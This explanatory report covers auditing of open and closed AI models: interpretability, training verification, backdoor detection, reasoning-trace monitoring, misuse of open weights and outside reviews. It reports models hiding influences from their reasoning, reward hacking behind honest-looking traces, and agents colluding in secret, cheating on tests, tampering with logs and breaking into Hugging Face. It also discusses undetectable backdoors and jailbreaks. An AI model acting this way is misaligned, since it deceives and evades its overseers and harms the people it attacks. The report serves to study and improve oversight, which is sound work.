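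Even if each neuron is readable, a model is hard to read when too many neurons work at once. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes neurons as sparse, meaning that few of them matter at any moment. In their test, they kept only the most active 7.8% of the neurons in the relevant parts of one model, and its prediction error rose by just 2.9%.

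inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this kind of test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% increase. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, falling from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest Gemma 3 still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest for each word or piece of a word. Someone tracing how a large model reached an answer therefore has much more to follow, even if every neuron has a clear meaning.

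This exchange would have been much harder with closed models. The researchers worked on models that anyone could download, and a critic could test their claims on many others within weeks. Their methods may later help the developers of closed models too. But no auditing game has yet shown that reading neurons works better than the black-box tools that did best in *AuditBench*.

### Did these weights come from this data?

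Even an auditor who understood every neuron in a model could not tell whether it was trained on the data its developer published. Retraining the model is expensive and produces different weights, so outsiders need another way to check. Zingg and colleagues assess several.

| Method | What the developer provides | How someone checks it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Copies of the weights saved during training | Repeat short stretches and see if the results are close | Too easy to cheat |
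| Verifiable training | A training process that others can repeat exactly | Repeat the training and compare the results | Demonstrated only up to about one billion parameters, and expensive for the checker |
| Attested training | A record signed by special hardware | Compare the record with the published code, data and weights | Works only for small models and fine-tuning, and requires trust in the hardware |

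Proof-of-learning has to tolerate small differences because an honest repeat of the training never matches the original perfectly. A dishonest developer can use that tolerance to pass off a false training history as real. Verifiable training removes the need for tolerance by controlling the sources of randomness. It has worked for models with about one billion parameters (individual weights), but leading models are far larger, and few outsiders could pay for the checking. A fourth idea is for the developer to attach a mathematical proof to the model, which would take little computation to check but too much to produce.

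Attested training is the most promising method for large models. The developer runs the training code in a sealed part of a processor. The hardware calculates a fingerprint of the code, which would change if anyone altered a single line, and signs it with a key certified by the manufacturer. The code then adds fingerprints of the data it used and the weights it produced. Users can calculate fingerprints from the published files and check whether they match. Newer graphics processors have sealed areas too, so Zingg and colleagues think the size limit may soon disappear. Even then, users would have to trust that nobody had broken into the sealed area.

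The public can use this method only if the developer publishes the weights, data and code, because otherwise it has nothing to compare with the record. Fully transparent models have little advantage over open-weight ones today, but this method would give them one. An auditor with private access to all three could make the same comparison for a closed model, but everyone else would have to trust the auditor's result.

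A perfect match would not show that the data was harmless. Some developers publish their data as a list of web addresses, and the pages may have changed since. Developers can also influence a model by choosing the order in which it is trained on the data. Zingg and colleagues suggest that a developer could publish a fingerprint of the whole collection, then use a public source of random numbers to select and order the data.

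### Looking for backdoors

Planting 250 documents in a model's training data can be enough to create a backdoor. If the data contains a billion documents, a team that read 100,000 of them at random would have about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of the planted ones, and it might not recognise them. Zingg and colleagues add that saboteurs can disguise their documents in sophisticated ways. If someone finds a planted document, it is hard to prove who put it there, since the developer may have unknowingly collected it from the web.

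Auditors can also examine the finished model. Some detectors need only black-box access, while others use the weights. Both kinds have worked in experiments, but they often fail when the harmful behaviour has no trigger. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), black-box auditors missed a model's hidden loyalty to a particular party when they didn't know which party to ask about, and knowing the party improved detection only modestly. The experiment does not show whether access to the weights would have revealed the loyalty.

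Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that some backdoors are undetectable, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as most experts believe. One part of their proof shows that a saboteur can defeat auditors with black-box access by adding a hidden check to any model, so that only inputs carrying a valid digital signature set off the backdoor. Nobody can produce such an input without the secret key, so no realistic amount of testing will find one. An auditor with white-box access might still notice the check itself.

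The other part covers auditors who can see everything, including the weights and training data. It applies to certain simple networks in which some weights are random. A saboteur can instead choose weights that contain a backdoor, and auditors would need an impractical amount of computing to distinguish them from random ones.

The proof rules out a practical test for backdoors that works on every possible network, so publishing the weights can't by itself assure users that a model has none. Some backdoors may still be detectable, since a careless saboteur may leave plenty of traces. The proof also doesn't show how to plant an undetectable backdoor in a language model trained in the usual way.

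Zingg and colleagues conclude that, for now, publishing data and weights does not meaningfully help people detect poisoned models. Publishing the training code may help a little, because reviewers can check how it selects and orders the data. Users may be able to weaken a backdoor without finding it. Researchers have shown in theory that a layer of software around a model, whether open or closed, can remove some kinds of backdoor.

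### Deep access without publication

Casper and colleagues proposed three ways to let auditors examine a model's internals while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They did not conclude that developers should publish their models.

The first is technical. Auditors can send the developer their own analysis programs, and the developer runs them on the model and returns the results. Auditors could develop these programs on a mock version of the model and data. This is hard to do safely because some kinds of results could allow someone to reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over what auditors may request. The second is physical. Auditors can work at the developer's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites. The third is legal, and includes confidentiality agreements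 and rules against conflicts of interest like those for financial auditors.

In some respects, such auditors would know more than people who download an open-weight model. They could see internal test results, the filters that run on the developer's servers, and the training data, which seems to have mattered a lot in the game with four teams. They could also learn whether the developer had already tried and failed to fix a problem.

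Public access lets anyone examine the model without asking permission, choose what to look for and publish the result, and it lets others repeat the work. This matters when audit tools are as unreliable as the ones in these experiments, since a single team can easily misjudge whether a model is honest. Private auditors depend on the developer for access, and Casper and colleagues warn that developers have strong incentives to restrict it unless the law requires otherwise.

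## Experiments and laboratory reports on publishing a model's reasoning

Anyone can read a reasoning trace, whereas auditors need special tools to read a model's internal states, and those tools often mislead them. But a trace is text that the model has learned to write, unlike source code, which the computer carries out exactly as written. Training can change a trace without changing the behaviour behind it. If readers object to what they find in published traces, and the developer responds by training the model to write more acceptable ones, publication can make the traces less informative.

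*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, explains why reasoning traces are revealing. Developers train reasoning models mainly by rewarding correct final answers. They normally don't reward or penalise the trace, so it can contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its answers, such as a plan to cheat.

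The design of current models also makes them write out some of their reasoning. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which produce each word by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers in one direction. A late result can get back to the early layers only as written text, so a long enough chain of steps has to pass through the reasoning trace. People may still not understand the text, and it may leave out steps that mattered. On easier problems, models often write out their reasoning but don't have to.

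### Who can see the reasoning

As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers only a summary of their newest models' reasoning. OpenAI has kept the raw reasoning from customers since its first reasoning model in 2024, and gave competition as one reason. It also wanted to leave the reasoning untrained so that it could monitor it, and didn't want users to see untrained text. Anthropic let customers read the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, but newer Claude models return summaries.

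Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, accept two reasons for withholding raw reasoning traces. They cite Anthropic for the concern that other developers could train their own models on the traces, and OpenAI for the concern that traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They therefore want developers to give raw traces to outside evaluators, governments and accredited researchers, but not to everyone. Google has said that it may share raw traces with outsiders when a particular safety question justifies it.

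People who run an open-weight reasoning model such as DeepSeek R1 can see everything it writes, including its reasoning, because it runs on their own machines. Its developer could have hidden the reasoning only by keeping the weights secret.

### How much the traces reveal

Reading a model's reasoning can make it much easier to catch cheating. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes OpenAI research from 2025 on a model that sometimes ended software tests early so that its work would seem to pass. A monitoring program given only the model's actions caught 60% of these cases, while one that was also given the reasoning caught 95%.

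A developer can get this benefit without publishing anything, by running the monitor on its own servers. OpenAI has said that its monitor would probably have caught the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but the monitor wasn't running at the time. Publication adds readers who might notice something the developer missed or preferred not to report. It also lets outsiders test how far anyone should trust the traces.

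The best-known test is Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, and examined the cases in which the model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning trace 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. For more troubling hints, such as an answer obtained through unauthorised access, the figures were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Traces that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

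In another experiment, Anthropic trained models in settings where following a wrong hint earned a reward. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most settings they disclosed it in their reasoning traces less than 2% of the time. Often they wrote long arguments that the wrong answer was right. Anthropic also trained Claude on hard maths and coding problems, hoping that a model that relied more on its reasoning would describe it more accurately. This helped at first, but the share of accurate traces levelled off at 28% on one test and 20% on another.

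These percentages depend partly on the AI model that judges whether a trace counts as an admission. A more basic objection is that using a hint takes almost no reasoning, so the model has no need to write that reasoning down. One commenter on an online forum called it a mistake to treat the result of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* as strong evidence against inspecting traces. Anthropic acknowledged that its questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning, and that models might have more trouble leaving out their real reasons on harder questions.

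Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this possibility on four open-weight models from Alibaba and Google. They kept only cases in which the model almost never got the answer without reasoning first (less than 1% of the time). One task was to diagnose thyroid disease from a patient's details. Let p₁ be how often the model gives the right diagnosis when it has a certain detail, and p₀ how often it does so without that detail. Then at least

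R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of its correct answers must have depended on the detail. Suppose the model is right 50% of the time when it knows the patient's sex and 40% of the time when it doesn't. R is then 20%, so at least a fifth of the traces behind its correct answers should acknowledge that the patient's sex played a part.

In the experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of these correct answers, and another clinical detail influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never mentioned either influence. Bürger and colleagues point out that a model may need to write down one part of a problem, such as converting laboratory values to familiar units, and still take the patient's sex into account without writing that down. They expect traces to be reliable when what a monitor is looking for itself takes many consecutive steps to work out. If they are right, traces would be better at exposing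 an elaborate plan to deceive than an unstated bias.

Bürger and colleagues could read complete reasoning traces because the models were open. Researchers who run similar tests on the newest closed models see only summaries, so they can't tell whether something missing from a summary was also missing from the full trace.

### Reasoning that is getting harder to monitor

Traces also seem to be losing some of their value. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was substantially harder to monitor through its reasoning than earlier models. It could also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon was also harder to monitor than its predecessors, although people could still read and learn from what it wrote.

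OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) attributes part of this trend to general progress in AI, because models that predict text better after their initial training can do more without written reasoning. Some design changes have the same effect, and OpenAI expects the problem to grow as models become more intelligent. It acknowledges that its measures are indirect, since a model that can work without written reasoning may still produce it. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover wants every leading developer to publish, as OpenAI has, how its models' skill at predicting text relates to what they can do without written reasoning.

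Models are also getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated the lack of such control as reassuring. Six months later, OpenAI reported that Astra had substantially more control than two earlier models. According to Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any current model, but nobody knew this when it came out because the test did not yet exist. A model that can control its reasoning won't necessarily do so, but a harmless-looking trace is less reassuring if the model could have written it that way on purpose.

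*Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, notes that key evidence for the good behaviour of OpenAI's Astra came from reading its reasoning traces. OpenAI has published some of its tests in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026), but outsiders would need Astra's raw traces to repeat them on that model.

### Rivals can train on traces

A worked solution teaches a model more than a bare answer, so reasoning traces are attractive for distillation. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained smaller open models on text written by its R1 model, which made them much better at maths. The text contained both reasoning and answers, so the result doesn't show how much the reasoning contributed.

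Developers now treat unauthorised distillation as an attack, and in February 2026 Anthropic published a post on detecting and preventing it. Withholding reasoning traces is only a partial defence, as Smirnov (2026) argues in *Why Hiding Chain-of-Thought Alone Doesn't Stop Distillation Attacks*. A rival can still train on the answers, which a company has to show its customers. 郑 (2026), in *GPT、Claude 遭遇窃听门*, also reports experiments that recovered hidden reasoning from the programming interfaces of Claude, GPT and Gemini.

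Distillation mainly harms the developer, because a rival cheaply gets the benefit of its investment. It may also harm outsiders if the copy has the original's abilities but not its safeguards. Users may benefit from a cheaper model. A developer that hides its traces to prevent copying is therefore mainly protecting its business. It protects other people's security only to the extent that the copies would be more dangerous than the original.

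### What a trace can give away

A model may work through a dangerous request before refusing it, and its reasoning trace may then contain some of the information it refuses to provide. A filter that checks only the final answer would miss this. An agent that works with someone's files may also copy private details into its trace. This does little harm if only the owner of the files reads the trace, but it would matter a great deal in a public archive.

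Traces can also show why a safeguard blocked a request, which would help an attacker reword the request. An explanation in plain words might be more useful than the confidence scores available to Nasr and colleagues' attacks. It is unclear how much this would raise an attacker's success rate. The question matters less for open-weight models, because attackers can remove the safeguards.

### Pressure to look good

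Korbak and colleagues considered whether developers should show reasoning traces to users, who could then notice and report problems. They worried that this might backfire, because a trace can embarrass a company or get it into legal trouble even if the answer is harmless. The company could then train the model to write traces that "look safe". The paper makes no recommendation.

Google has since provided evidence on what such training does. Its report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which accompanies Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any released model. In that run, a penalty for shortcuts (ways to score well without really doing the task) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. As Cheng quotes the report, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.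 But signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

This model's traces suggested that cheating had fallen by more than half, but it had probably increased. If the signs in the solutions roughly track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silent, there were about 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. In a comparable run, Google kept the penalty from affecting the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

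Google accidentally penalised reasoning that the public never saw, so its run isn't evidence that publishing reasoning has the same effect. A developer can publish a model's reasoning without penalising it. Publication would have this effect only if readers complained and the developer gave in by training the model on how its traces look. The Google run shows what can happen after such training, but not how often developers would give in.

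Publishing a model's reasoning could also unintentionally affect its training. Korbak and colleagues note that when the people who rate a model's answers can see its reasoning, the reasoning may influence their ratings, which then shape the model. Customers who see published reasoning could have the same effect if the developer trains on their ratings. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping such ratings out of training.

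The amount of pressure probably matters too. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some models in training, including released ones, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* found that the evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident would otherwise have raised. But when OpenAI deliberately penalized a model's reasoning, in the experiment that Naru News describes, the model cheated less often and its traces stopped mentioning the cheating that remained.

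Traces can become misleading even when no one tries to make them look better. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports on models trained with a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model. These models learned to cheat while their traces described honest attempts to solve the problem. Keeping the traces secret would not have prevented this, but publishing them might have helped someone notice the mismatch.

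Training can also improve traces. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a method that made the reasoning of several models more informative, including some whose reasoning had become harder to monitor. The paper leaves open whether the improvement would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade it. A developer under public pressure could use such a method instead of making its traces look harmless. The reaction to Astra suggests that some of the pressure would favor more informative traces, since critics attacked OpenAI for making the model's reasoning less useful to monitors, not for anything embarrassing in the text. OpenAI released the model anyway, so Davies and Bearman doubt that damage to a company's reputation is enough to preserve readable reasoning.

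### Ways to share reasoning

A developer that keeps its weights closed can choose how much reasoning to share and with whom. The table compares four options on the three drawbacks. Its entries are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

| Option | Copying by rivals | Private data and safeguards | Pressure on the trace | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Easiest | Most exposed | Strongest | Every trace they produce |
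| Published summaries | Harder, but still possible | Less exposed if the summary leaves them out | Falls mostly on the summary | Little, since they can't compare the summary with the trace |
| Delayed samples | Hard, if the samples are few | Developer can remove them first | Weaker, if the developer can't choose the samples | Only the traces in the sample |
| Private access for auditors | Hard, unless an auditor leaks them | Exposed only to auditors | Weakest | Nothing directly, but auditors can check raw traces |

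Because a separate step turns the reasoning trace into a summary, the developer can make the summary polite, safe and free of private details without training the model to write a different trace. This protects the original trace for the developer's own monitor. But the same step can also remove signs of misbehaviour, so the summary is poor evidence for everyone else.

Publishing samples after a delay would let the public see raw text with fewer drawbacks. OpenAI has published excerpts of raw text. In one, a model instructed not to use code writes about whether anyone could find out if it did, then writes that the code would be visible, so it had better obey. Such excerpts show outsiders what misbehaviour in a trace can look like, but they can't show how common it is if the developer selects them. An outside body could choose traces at random, with the developer allowed to remove only personal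 or dangerous details.

Even a random sample would usually miss rare problems. If one trace in 10,000 contains a sign of serious misbehaviour, a sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including one. The developer's monitor can scan every trace, so samples are more useful for checking the monitor than for replacing it.

Private access gives auditors the most evidence for the least exposure. Several developers have already shared raw traces from their internal models with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, in a pilot assessment in early 2026. Auditors who also have the internal states could use them to check the written reasoning, as far as the tools allow. Private access creates little pressure to make traces attractive, because auditors are looking for problems. A developer might still want to avoid a bad report, so its auditors need to know whether it has trained the model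 on the content of its traces.

Developers can publish measurements of their models' reasoning traces without publishing the traces themselves. Davies and Bearman propose five things to report: whether outsiders have access to the raw text and relevant details of the model's design, whether people can read the text, whether it reflects the model's real reasoning, how much misbehaviour monitors miss, and how much the traces help monitors. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all fully report how much the traces help monitors, but only partly report the other four. The companies also use different tests, so readers can't tell from the published figures whose models' reasoning is the most reliable. Outsiders can't confirm the figures without the traces, which is a reason to give auditors access even when developers publish measurements.

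## What has happened with released weights and with private access

Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download, and others show its internals only to reviewers they have chosen. The best-known early case of restricted weights becoming public is LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied, but about a week later someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people were already passing the files directly from computer to computer, so there was no central server to shut down. Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had LLaMA running on a laptop.

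The LLaMA leak is weak evidence about the danger of open weights. LLaMA was a poor model by later standards, and in July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download its successor, so nobody can separate the effects of the leak from those of the official release. The leak is better evidence about private access, because once Meta had given copies to many researchers, the secrecy of the weights depended on the least careful of them. Reviewers who examine a model on the developer's own servers don't create this risk.

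Attackers can also steal weights. Bengio and colleagues wrote in the second International AI Safety Report that nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft by December 2025. They added that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

### Copies without safeguards

Fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards cheaply, and many people have shared models modified in this way. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), Bahrad Sokhansanj counted 8,608 repositories of them. The 20 modified models he tested complied with unsafe requests 80% of the time on average, compared with 19% for unmodified models.

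This count measures the supply of these files, not the harm done with them. Many people who download one probably never use it dangerously. They may be novelists whose models refuse to write violent scenes or researchers testing a filter, though fraudsters may download the same file.

The evidence on images is much clearer. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), by Will Hawkins and colleagues at Oxford, found almost 35,000 downloadable add-ons for making fake images of particular adults, 96% of them women. People had downloaded these add-ons nearly 15 million times in total. Because each add-on is made to depict a particular person, much of what people wanted it for is clear from the file itself.

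### Attacks with cheap models

Evidence of harm from language models took longer to appear. In September 2026, Martin wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks.

Two months later, on November 24, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which described a marked rise since September in attacks that used "agentic offensive frameworks". These programs direct an AI model through the steps of a break-in. Security testers originally developed them to look for weaknesses in systems they had permission to attack. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the low cost of the attacks to the frameworks "combined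 with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to closed models without the developer's permission.

Artex, the framework that attracted the most attention, was reportedly behind an October break-in at the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting only known weaknesses and that standard security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The frameworks are also so noisy on a network that defenders can easily detect them, though future versions may be quieter.

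CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that leave more and more decisions to AI agents. Eric Loui, an analyst at CrowdStrike, said that older open models such as DeepSeek's work well enough for many of these groups, because the models' safeguards are easy to overcome and an attacker can always start again. In one attack, on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, an agent with only rudimentary instructions found a flaw and exploited it within 90 minutes. CyberScoop does not name the model the attacker used.

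The NCSC groups open-weight models with resold access to closed ones and gives no breakdown. Without open-weight models, some of these attackers would presumably have bought resold access instead. The developer of a closed model can at least look for resellers and close their accounts, but nobody can cut off an attacker who runs a model on their own machine.

Misuse of open models is harder to count because a developer that publishes weights lacks the usage records that a closed developer has. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose open ones to avoid being watched. Closed developers may report many cases of misuse because they are looking for it, and a short list of known cases for an open model doesn't show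 that it is rarely misused.

### How much did open weights add?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, proposes looking at the marginal risk of open models, which is the harm people can do with them beyond what they could do anyway with closed models, search engines and other tools. Even a complete list of attacks that used open models would not show how much harm those models had caused, because some of the attackers would have managed without them.

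To estimate marginal risk, an analyst specifies a threat, then asks how serious it would be without open models and how well existing defences cope. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, asks how easily defenders could respond, and lists the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues found that most studies of the dangers of open models had skipped some of these steps, and that the research at the time was not good enough to measure marginal risk.

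They also judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images made without the subject's consent. The table, whose entries are judgements rather than measurements, updates this comparison with the later evidence on hacking.

| | Sexual images of real people | Hacking in late 2026 |
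|---|---|---|
| Possible without open weights | Editing photographs by hand, which takes skill and time | Older attack tools, and resold access to closed models |
| Existing defences | Removing images after someone has shared them | Patches, monitoring and standard security practice |
| What open weights add | Convincing images in large numbers, made in private | Cheap, persistent attacks, with no supplier who can close the account |
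| Can defenders respond? | Hardly, since the victim has nothing to patch | Mostly, if they patch in time |

The marginal risk of hacking from open models has probably risen since 2024, because the models have become much better at it. The size of the increase depends on how easily attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

The effect of releasing weights also depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year, and Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites an estimate of six months to a year. A lag seems to make open models safer, because if the public can already use a better closed model, an open model adds risk only through its weaker safeguards.

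This reasoning fails when the closed model's developer restricts access to it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, so most attackers could not use it. An open model of similar ability would add greatly to what those attackers could do, even if it arrived a year later and was no more capable than existing models. Britain's AI Security Institute expects such models soon, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*.

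In that situation, the lag between closed and open models mainly gives defenders time. If the best closed model can find a certain kind of flaw in April and an open model can do so the following January, software makers have nine months to find and fix such flaws first. That time helps only if they have access to the closed model and enough people to write the patches, and many maintainers of open-source software have neither.

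Wallace and colleagues warned that small increases in marginal risk can add up over a series of releases. Suppose each new open model adds 5% to the existing risk. Every developer can truthfully say that its release made little difference, but after 14 releases the risk has almost doubled. A developer can account for this by also comparing its model with a fixed starting point, such as the open models of two years earlier.

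### What defenders gained

Kapoor and colleagues' test can also be applied to defenders, by asking what they could do only because someone had published the weights. Safety research is the clearest case. For example, the studies of planted quirks and of incomplete reasoning traces depended on models that anyone could download.

A hospital or law firm can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending confidential files to another company. Bengio and colleagues count this control over data among the main benefits of open weights, along with the ability to adapt models to minority languages and to work such as medical note-taking. Running the model locally removes the risk of a leak from the AI company's servers, but the organization has to keep its own servers secure.

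Open weights can also help in an emergency, as they did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Notes by Lex's *OpenAI and Hugging Face security incident July 21 2026* (2026) recounts Hugging Face's complaint that safety guardrails had kept it from using the leading commercial models in its response. Much of investigating an attack looks like preparing one. Madhavapeddy likewise turned to an open-weight model after Claude Fable refused to help him. Strict safeguards on closed models therefore make open ones more valuable to defenders as well as attackers.

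Outsiders have also found flaws that developers corrected in later versions, though the best example concerns published training data. In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public list of links to billions of images, included links to child sexual abuse material. Developers had used parts of the list to train Stable Diffusion, a popular open-weight image generator. The organisation behind LAION-5B withdrew it and in August 2024 published a new version without 2,236 of the links. Stanford's researchers could check the list only because it was public. A company could have had the same problem in a secret collection without outsiders knowing.

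### Why nobody can recall a model

Correcting the list did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. Runway, which had published Stable Diffusion 1.5, deleted the model from Hugging Face in August 2024 without explaining why. Other users had kept copies, and the model was soon available on the same site under a different name.

Bengio and colleagues consider deleting released weights a significant barrier to casual misuse, since many people will not search for a file that has disappeared from the main sites. Deletion does little against a motivated attacker. A developer that regrets a release cannot delete the copies on other people's computers, and usually doesn't know who has them.

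Corrections to released weights are also hard to deliver, even to people who would welcome them. A developer can only publish improved weights, announce them and hope that users notice. Someone who has fine-tuned the old version must repeat that work on the new one. If a company has built the old version into a product, its customers might not know which model the product contains.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of an open-weight model's users switch to a corrected version. The share is probably low, judging by ordinary software, whose users are slow to install patches even with update systems that models lack.

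The best time to find a serious flaw in an open-weight model is therefore before its release. Bengio and colleagues suggest giving auditors full access then, or releasing the model to progressively larger groups. In either case, private access comes first, and the developer publishes the weights only if the results are good enough.

### What chosen reviewers have found

Private access has led to some quick repairs, by OpenAI's own account. In September 2025, the company said CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer for its user. Together, the flaws let an attacker take over a user's session about half of the time. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. It also said Britain's AI Security Institute had tested its safeguards against biological misuse and sent more than a dozen reports of ways to bypass them. The institute had access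 that customers don't have, including to the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations.

The largest outside review so far concerned the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI let two staff members of METR, a non-profit evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days in its offices. The three reviewers read records of what the agents had done, including the agents' reasoning traces. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they accepted no payment.

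OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on every exercise. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheating, and some tried to tamper with the logs. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked it mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

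noze also reports that about 7% of the transcripts the team examined were fake, so the investigators could not take the records at face value. An outsider with only a published selection of transcripts would have had little chance of discovering this. In this case, private access revealed far more than customers or the public could have found on their own.

It also had narrow limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside team to examine only July 7 to 13. The team's remit excluded the agents' earlier misbehaviour in training, their later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's handling of the case. The team was therefore not asked to judge whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack, although Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's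 own report as conceding that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response.

Readers raised further objections in the comments on the LessWrong copy of the investigation. The team could not question the model responsible for most of the activity, because OpenAI had shut it down and said its own researchers could not use it either. The three investigators also had far more text than they could read in six days, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to analyse it. A version of GPT-5.6 had played a small part in the incident. In at least one case, an analysis agent failed to make clear that another agent had acted deceptively, and the investigators had to correct the account.

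One commenter argued that the report could not be called independent, because OpenAI could remove material and decide whether to invite the team again. This is a fair description of the arrangement, since a reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be polite even if nobody asks for it. But it goes too far as a criticism of the findings. Wijk and colleagues say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back twice when the two days first planned were not enough.

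METR proposes that AI companies log all such incidents and examine the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out these investigations or at least review them. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, so investigating only after a famous break-in would miss most of them.

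### Bounties and flaw reports

In a bug bounty, a company publishes rules and pays people who report flaws. This lets it recruit many more reviewers than it could invite to its offices. Most bounties for AI models offer only black-box access, so the company gains reviewers without publishing any internals.

Anthropic's tests of a filter against jailbreaks show how the extra reviewers can help find weaknesses. In the first test, 183 invited people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a prototype, and none found a universal jailbreak, one that works on all the forbidden questions. In February 2025, the company opened a later version to anyone for about a week. Of the 339 participants, four got through every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The two versions differed, so the comparison isn't exact, but it fits the results of Nasr and colleagues' competition, in which a large crowd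 also succeeded.

Bounties usually cover only the problems a company has chosen to pay for. A researcher who finds something else may have nowhere to report it, and the company's terms of service may forbid the testing that uncovered it. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes three remedies adapted from software security. Researchers would use a standard form for reporting flaws, and companies would accept reports on a wide range of problems and promise not to punish people who had tested in good faith. A shared centre would pass each report to every developer whose models might have the same flaw.

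The third proposal matters most for open-weight models. An attack refined on one model sometimes works on others, and thousands of products may contain modified copies of the same weights. A report sent only to the original developer would reach few of the people who need it. The centre could warn the companies that host or sell those copies, though it could not make them act.

Longpre and colleagues' proposals would make outside testing less dependent on the developer's permission, but would not give anyone access to a closed model's weights or reasoning. This goal is more modest than providing such access, but it could apply to far more people than METR's six days at OpenAI did.

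### When access depends on the company

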